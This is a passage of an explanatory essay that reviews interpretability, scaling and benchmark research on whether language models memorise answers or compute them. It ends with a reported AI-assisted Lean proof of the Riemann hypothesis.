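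Computation per answer can grow while the pretrained network stays the same. Kaplan's December 2026 article sets OpenAI's pretraining losses beside scores on an index that combines many tests, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
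| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out in February 2025, predicts text better than the other three, but o3 scores 12 points higher. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning, and both write out long reasoning before they answer. The table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but pretraining can explain very little of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

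Running more agents can make a rare success very likely, even though each individual model stays the same. Suppose one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and a program can check each answer. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Extra attempts don't help if the chance for a single attempt is zero or if all the copies make the same mistake. Three hundred agents is now a small number. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon run at once, though this is an upper bound that assumes cheap models.

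### How much of the progress comes from algorithms

Developers can also build more capable models with the same amount of computation by improving their methods. Kaplan reports that such algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

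*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. So size may have contributed a good deal to Anthropic's strongest models. Even a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would have used roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³.

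*My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress due to algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%. Any such figure depends on the size of the training run in which one measures the improvements, because many of them help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for the technique of splitting a network into experts. Suppose the technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts it and also moves from the smaller run to the larger one gains a factor of 400,000 overall. Measuring the technique in the small run attributes a factor of 1.1 to it and about 360,000 to computation, while measuring it in the large run attributes 4 to it and 100,000 to computation.

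The transformer, the design behind current language models, is a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues to argue that the transformer's advantage over older LSTM networks, which read text one token at a time, grows with scale. Much of the benefit of this algorithmic advance appeared only because developers then trained very large transformers. Discovering algorithms takes computation too. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

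Kaplan's figures therefore count against the claim that models gained their new abilities only because they got bigger. If that were true, GPT-4.5 would have beaten o3. The figures are consistent with Anderson's point, and with the weaker claim that today's abilities need a large network and a great deal of training. They also partly support Dreyfus and Marcus, since developers had to change their methods as well as add computers. But the new methods still train neural networks, mostly transformers, so these improvements don't support a critic who expected that whole approach to reach its limits. A large network can perform more elaborate computations than a small one, but its size doesn't determine which computations training will produce.

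## Do networks look up answers or compute them?

Interpretability researchers study a network's internals to find out whether it looks up its answers or computes them. They have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every number inside a network while it runs, change any of them and run it again.

In many experiments, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that reads some fact from the network's internal numbers, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers delete or alter those numbers and see whether the output changes as they predicted. The most complete results are for very small networks.

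### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. Any total of 113 or more wraps around, so 50 + 80 = 17. The network had one layer and roughly 226,000 parameters. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

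At first the network memorised its training sums. It quickly got all of them right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this grokking.

The network had room to memorise all 12,769 answers, so lack of space did not force the change. The answers amount to about 87,000 bits, and even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the network could hold twice that. Nanda and colleagues trace the change to weight decay, a common part of training that keeps pushing parameters towards zero. The method the network ended up with needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers did. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never made the change.

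The researchers worked out the method from the parameters. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. On one of its circles, counting up by one means turning through 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6°. Leaving out whole turns, that puts 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The two angles add up to 38.2°, which is where 17 is. The network has only the sine and cosine of each angle to work with, so it adds angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

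cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Here that gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79, the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 38.2°. The right answer, 17, has no gap and scores 1. But 25 is only 3.2° away and scores 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network therefore repeats the calculation on four more circles, where each step is a different fraction of a turn, and adds up the scores. If all five circles counted equally, the scores would be:

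| Size of one step | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 of a turn | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35/113 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52/113 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some circles more weight than others. It did much worse when the researchers removed any one of the five circles from its output, but its loss fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five circles.

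They also followed the circles through training. The network built its method gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but its performance on new sums hardly improved until afterwards, when it jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers. For much of that time, anyone who tested only the network's answers would have taken it for a lookup table, although it already contained much of a general method.

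Other small networks do not always learn this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same sums. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a different kind of network that works with numbers as images.

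Clock multiplication seemed messier, because networks that learned it appeared to use every available frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this came from analysing them with a tool suited to addition. A more suitable tool reveals that the network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers find no tidy method in a network, they may be analysing it with the wrong tool.

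### The board inside Othello-GPT

Adding on a clock is a single step, so it doesn't show whether a network keeps track of a situation that changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello to test this. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the player's own colour. A move is legal only if it flips something, so listing the legal moves requires knowing the current colour of the discs.

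The researchers trained a network of roughly 25 million parameters, called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given to it as a list of squares, with no information about the board or the rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening, the copy's top-rated move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

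A probe could read the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the numbers so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. If the network used this internal board, its predictions should change to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position across 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59), and the network could not have looked up the legal moves for those boards in a record of past games.

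Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated probe to read the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the network labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A much simpler probe for "mine" and "yours" read the board with 99.6% accuracy, and the researchers could edit a square by adding a single list of numbers at each layer. In the second half of the game, however, the network often arrives at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway.

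Li and colleagues cite Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to one version of that argument. The network was trained only on strings of moves, yet it built a usable representation of the board. But Othello is a favourable case because the moves determine the board completely, whereas a conversation about coconuts doesn't determine what a coconut looks like.

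The result holds for more than one model design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model. Unlike Othello-GPT, it was designed to be useful. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute with 30 million features. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced how the features affect one another, then changed the corresponding activity in the real model to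 see whether it behaved as expected.

In one example, the model had to complete "36+59=". The researchers found that it used two paths in parallel. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums that end in 5. The other uses only the numbers' approximate sizes and produces an estimate near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two results gives the right answer. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

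The digit path contains a lookup table. The model has memorised what pairs of final digits add up to, as schoolchildren do. The size path has a coarser table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. But a complete table of sums for numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, while the digit table needs only 100.

The model also uses the digit table in many contexts where the prompt doesn't state a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 became active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. It also became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. In each case the model first has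 to work out that it needs to add, and what to add. The researchers don't know how it does that.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is not the method researchers had found it using. So a model's explanation of how it got an answer is poor evidence of how it actually got it.

Networks also answer some factual questions by combining retrieval and calculation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The model also uses a shortcut in parallel that links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

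Lindsey and colleagues also had the model write a rhyming couplet in which the first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose each word as it went along and look for a rhyme only at the end. In 25 other poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time, usually rewording the rest of the line to fit. People who picture the model as a phone's autocomplete don't expect the end of a line to affect how it starts. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their method had missed it.

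Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report something similar in Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess program. The network represents the best moves later in a line of play, and in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

Scott Alexander's example of Claude counting characters to place line breaks comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The model, again Claude 3.5 Haiku, receives only tokens, so it gets the count by adding up their lengths. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small network as it learns the same task. The network represents the character count on a curve that forms at about the time its line-break predictions become accurate. Deleting the corresponding numbers makes no difference early in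 training, but the network comes to depend on them as the curve forms.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also does much of its processing in a form that isn't specific to one language. When it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, most of the important features are the same. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features it shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. This compares only two models, but if the larger model had just memorised more phrases, we would have little reason to expect it to share more features between languages.

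Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. Even for those, they think they have found only a small part of what the model does.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) come to a less flattering conclusion about how models do arithmetic. They gave short problems such as "226 − 68 =" to four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They found the components that mattered by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. In the smaller Llama model, these components accounted for 96% of performance, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough in the layers that produce the answer.

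Most of these neurons follow crude rules. For example, one becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder. The rules can give the answer only in combination. If one rule raises the scores of results from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and a third rule can distinguish between them. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they describe as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

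An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this sort. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems where it didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off just 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The researchers also looked at Pythia at different points in its training, starting from the first at which it was good at arithmetic. It relied on heuristics at every point they checked, and they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The clock network, by contrast, first memorised answers and then switched to computing them.

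On the problems that the smaller Llama model got wrong, its rules added less to the score of the correct answer than on those it got right, even though more neurons matched the problem on average. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers train and build models.

Nikankin and colleagues' findings agree with Anthropic's more than the two descriptions suggest. Using different models and methods, both groups found rules for approximate size and rules for final digits. Anthropic's researchers also describe the parts of the addition method as heuristics. In practice, it matters whether such a method extends to larger numbers, as schoolbook addition does. A rule tied to results between 150 and 180 clearly doesn't. But Nikankin and colleagues tested answers that the models gave at once, and a model that writes out its working can split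 a long sum into short ones. They also warn that they may have found the rules they were prepared to recognise, and that all four models read numbers like 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit.

### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

Perhaps the best evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require deeper knowledge comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of force.

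Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new solar systems extremely well. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. The researchers then trained it a little more, this time to predict the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true forces at 1% of the points. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have needed very few examples, but this one did badly.

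Next they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, and it found five different laws, all nonsense. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass. When they repeated this with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

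A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have learned the mass from the positions. To make the test fairer, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the extra training. After that, only the distance changed within a system, and the network still failed. They also got a nonsensical law from a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

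They ran a smaller test on three large language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law appears often in the text these models learned from. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The test shows that a model, like a physics student, can fail to apply a law it could easily state.

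In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the orbit network failed because it had learned too rough a map of space to discover a law about distance. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network started with no indication that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the map it had learned, they found that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud.

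They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits more accurately. Given 100 past positions, a network represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. In effect, it had learned Kepler's method. When the researchers let a network see only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because

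next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The networks with the long history made better predictions, since fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Training a network only to predict therefore doesn't favor Newton's laws over fitting an ellipse. These experiments give some support to Marcus's call for built-in knowledge, although what Liu and colleagues built in was very general. But the experiments relied on probes, and Vafa and colleagues object that a probe can't show which of several representations a network uses. To answer the original criticism fully, someone would have to give the new networks the same extra training on forces.

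The two groups also mean slightly different things by a world model. For Li and colleagues, Othello-GPT has one because it represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues ask whether a network relies on the same representation when it learns something new. To test this, also with Othello, they assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board position, gave a trained transformer 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same position. It did no better than an untrained transformer. It often gave the same label to different positions that allowed the same moves, as if it had kept only what it needed for its original task.

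The earlier training helped a lot with a more natural question, though. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to report which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one starting from scratch. The network's knowledge of the board seems to carry over to new tasks, but unevenly.

### What remains of the table picture

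These experiments do support part of the view that networks look things up. The clock network began by memorising. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a stored table of final digits and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Nikankin and colleagues treat each neuron they studied as a memory entry, with a pattern that triggers it and a set of answers it promotes. A language model probably does contain an enormous number of memorised rules.

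But a model that stores only parts of answers can still answer questions whose answers it hasn't stored. Intel's original Pentium processor used a stored table to help it divide, and it could divide numbers that nobody had divided before. Similarly, Claude's digit table helps with sums the model has never seen, because other parts of the network select the right entry and combine it with an estimate of size. It would be more reasonable to expect errors where a rule is missing or weak, and these could turn up in the middle of problems that look easy. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that the Pentium got some divisions slightly wrong, and Intel traced the fault to five missing entries in the table.

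These experiments can refute universal claims, but they are less useful for estimating how much of a model's work is retrieval. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a network trained to predict a sequence can only recombine sequences it has seen, and the orbit network refutes the claim that good predictions prove a network has found the underlying law. Neither shows which case is more typical of a large model. Researchers choose tasks they can analyse, and Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and bigger circuits than the model they took apart by hand. Even a single model can look up the answer to one prompt and compute the answer to another.

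Generalising from these results to long pieces of work would be especially risky. The language models in these studies added two numbers, named a capital or finished a couplet. A model that writes a proof or a large program runs its network many thousands of times, with its earlier output as part of the input. Even if each run used only a bag of heuristics, the whole process could still follow a sound method, as when a person who knows the times tables by heart multiplies long numbers on paper.

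## Does training on text prediction limit what a model can do?

Anyone who thinks of a model as autocomplete should expect it to do best when the right answer is likely text. This may be the most useful prediction to draw from that picture, because we can use it to tell where a model will go wrong. Researchers have found that the prediction holds even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

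### Ciphers with unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. One was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding means shifting every letter back by that number, whatever the message says. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and only 13% when it was a jumble like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

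The models also did better with a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is about 60 times rarer online. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues had predicted both effects. They expected models to do better on common tasks because the training text contains more examples of them. Their prediction about likely answers came from Bayes' rule, which says that

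*P*(output given input) is proportional to *P*(input given output) × *P*(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. Only one answer fits, so a model that applied the cipher perfectly would give every other answer a first factor of zero. Suppose a less certain model gives the right answer a first factor of 0.6 and a wrong answer 0.1. If the wrong answer is 20 times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.6 to 2, and the model rates the wrong answer higher. A model's errors can follow this pattern even if it doesn't calculate the two factors separately.

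The researchers claim only that unlikely answers are harder for a model, and most of their prompts did not ask for any written working. When they tested OpenAI's o1, which writes out long working, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found the same pattern at a higher level:

| Model and task | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
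| GPT-4, decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| o1, decoding a shift cipher | 92% | 47% |

On the cipher, o1 did almost as well with jumbled words as GPT-4 had done with ordinary sentences. It also nearly closed the gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of a task. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, although it used far more tokens for the second letters. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder.

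*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) later found something similar in GPT-5. When the model had to work out the results of small programs, it used more tokens and was less accurate if the programs broke the usual conventions. A larger token allowance did not solve the problem.

The autocomplete picture is a good guide to which of two similar questions a model is more likely to get wrong. It is much less useful for predicting how often a model will be wrong, a rate that changed a great deal between GPT-4 and o1.

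### Word problems with new numbers

If a model has only learned to repeat familiar solutions, it should make more mistakes when a familiar problem changes slightly. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school arithmetic problems from a standard test and wrote 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that models try to copy the reasoning steps in their training data.

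This part of the result has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers on average, which makes the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the effect disappeared in half of the remaining cases.

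That retest did not cover the more striking experiment, in which the Apple researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes an example: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's were "a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, because small ones still count, but anyone who assumes that every number must be used will subtract five. Clauses like this lowered scores by up to 65%.

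Such distractions still mislead more recent models, though less often. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, models averaged 70% in the "red herring overload" category. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 93%, while the much older GPT-4o Mini got 40%. On questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, the average was only 40%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 73%. Someone who pictures the model as a brilliant human would not expect these errors.

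### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), was much more controversial. It tested models that write out their working, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

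On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy fell to zero with more. Near that point they wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took the results as further evidence that even these models can't reason reliably beyond their training data.

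*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three objections. First, listing every move takes a lot of text, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. Second, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

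The objection about the river puzzle was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases. They pointed out that models had mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

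The objection about length is weaker. The table below uses Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a player with 99.9% accuracy per move would finish without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost nil |

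Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the output limit can explain its failures on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks but not with eight, where the first mistake usually came around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still began to fail at about eight disks.

Lawsen's programs don't settle the matter either. They show that the models had the method in some form, but the program is a textbook exercise, which a model could repeat without understanding it.

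The table also shows why a sudden collapse is poor evidence that a model isn't reasoning. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp falls on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and argues that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. If a player understands the method perfectly but slips on average once in a thousand moves, their chance of finishing without a mistake falls from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve.

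Real models do not make independent slips at a fixed rate. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this assumption fits the data badly. They suppose instead that small errors in attention build up over a long task until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2 it simplifies to

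accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.00001, accuracy is almost 100% at a length of 100, 67% at 300 and 10% at 1,000. Across eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, and about 200,000 prompts, the formula mostly fitted the results of three models well, though it failed completely in one case. On this account, the models lose accuracy on long tasks for much the same reason that a tired clerk does, and nothing follows about whether they were reasoning.

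Engineers can work around this kind of noise. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Single models have also improved. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at rearranging stacks of blocks, another of Apple's puzzles, and that the length of its reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

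But models are still weak at exact work over many steps. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on predicting the exact output of programs. With reasoning set to high, it got 93% right for short inputs and 77% for long ones. With reasoning off, it got 46% and 33%.

### Predicting more than the writers knew

Predicting text well can require knowledge that its writers lacked. Many people miss this because they infer from the autocomplete picture that a model can't become more capable than the people whose text it learned from. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down what happens to each patient. One patient farms bats, arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record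 the fever, but a model has to predict it from the earlier part of the note. To do this well for many patients, the model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

A person can multiply two large prime numbers in a few minutes and write down the product, followed by the two primes. A model predicting that text from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes. Factoring is far harder than multiplying.

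These examples show that the skills that improve text prediction can go beyond what humans know, but not that training will produce those skills. A network that can't factor large numbers will keep predicting those primes badly, and the orbit network predicted the planets' motion very well without finding Newton's law.

Suppose a model could work out a patient's disease, but doctors usually recorded the wrong diagnosis in such cases. A perfect predictor would write the wrong diagnosis too, because that is what usually comes next in the text. Pretraining can therefore give a model knowledge without training it to use that knowledge.

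### Rewards in place of examples

Reinforcement learning changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose 60% of the people who discuss a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer. Pretraining pushes a model towards giving that answer 60% of the time. If developers then reward only correct answers, training pushes the figure towards zero, even if most of the people who wrote about the puzzle were wrong. A common rule for the update is

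change in parameters ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of log *P*(attempt).

The reinforcement learning rule raises the probability of attempts that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest. It does not compare them with what a person would have written. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this move from minimising prediction errors to maximising reward may be a key to o1's improvement.

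Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers, and it can't reward a solution that the model never produces, so the first successes have to come from what the model learned in pretraining. Shojaee and colleagues found that on one set of mathematics problems, models without this training did about as well as models with it when they were allowed enough attempts to use the same number of tokens. On newer competition problems, the models with the training did better. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the newer problems required more reasoning or because the older ones had leaked into the training data.

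Early training of this kind may mostly make rare successes common, but the process can repeat. Once a model regularly gets halfway through a proof, its occasional lucky attempts can get further, and more training can make those common too. It is hard to predict how far this can go, but mathematicians now have some results to judge by.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a probability of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime. We would then expect about 78,630 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis says that for any limit *n*, the difference between the expected and actual counts never gets much larger than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000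 when *n* is a million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further checks, which also confirmed a 76,000-line version.

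Alpöge contributed part of the thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also depends on a library of formal mathematics that people spent years building. The result is therefore joint, although by Alpöge's account the model went further than he could.

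### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

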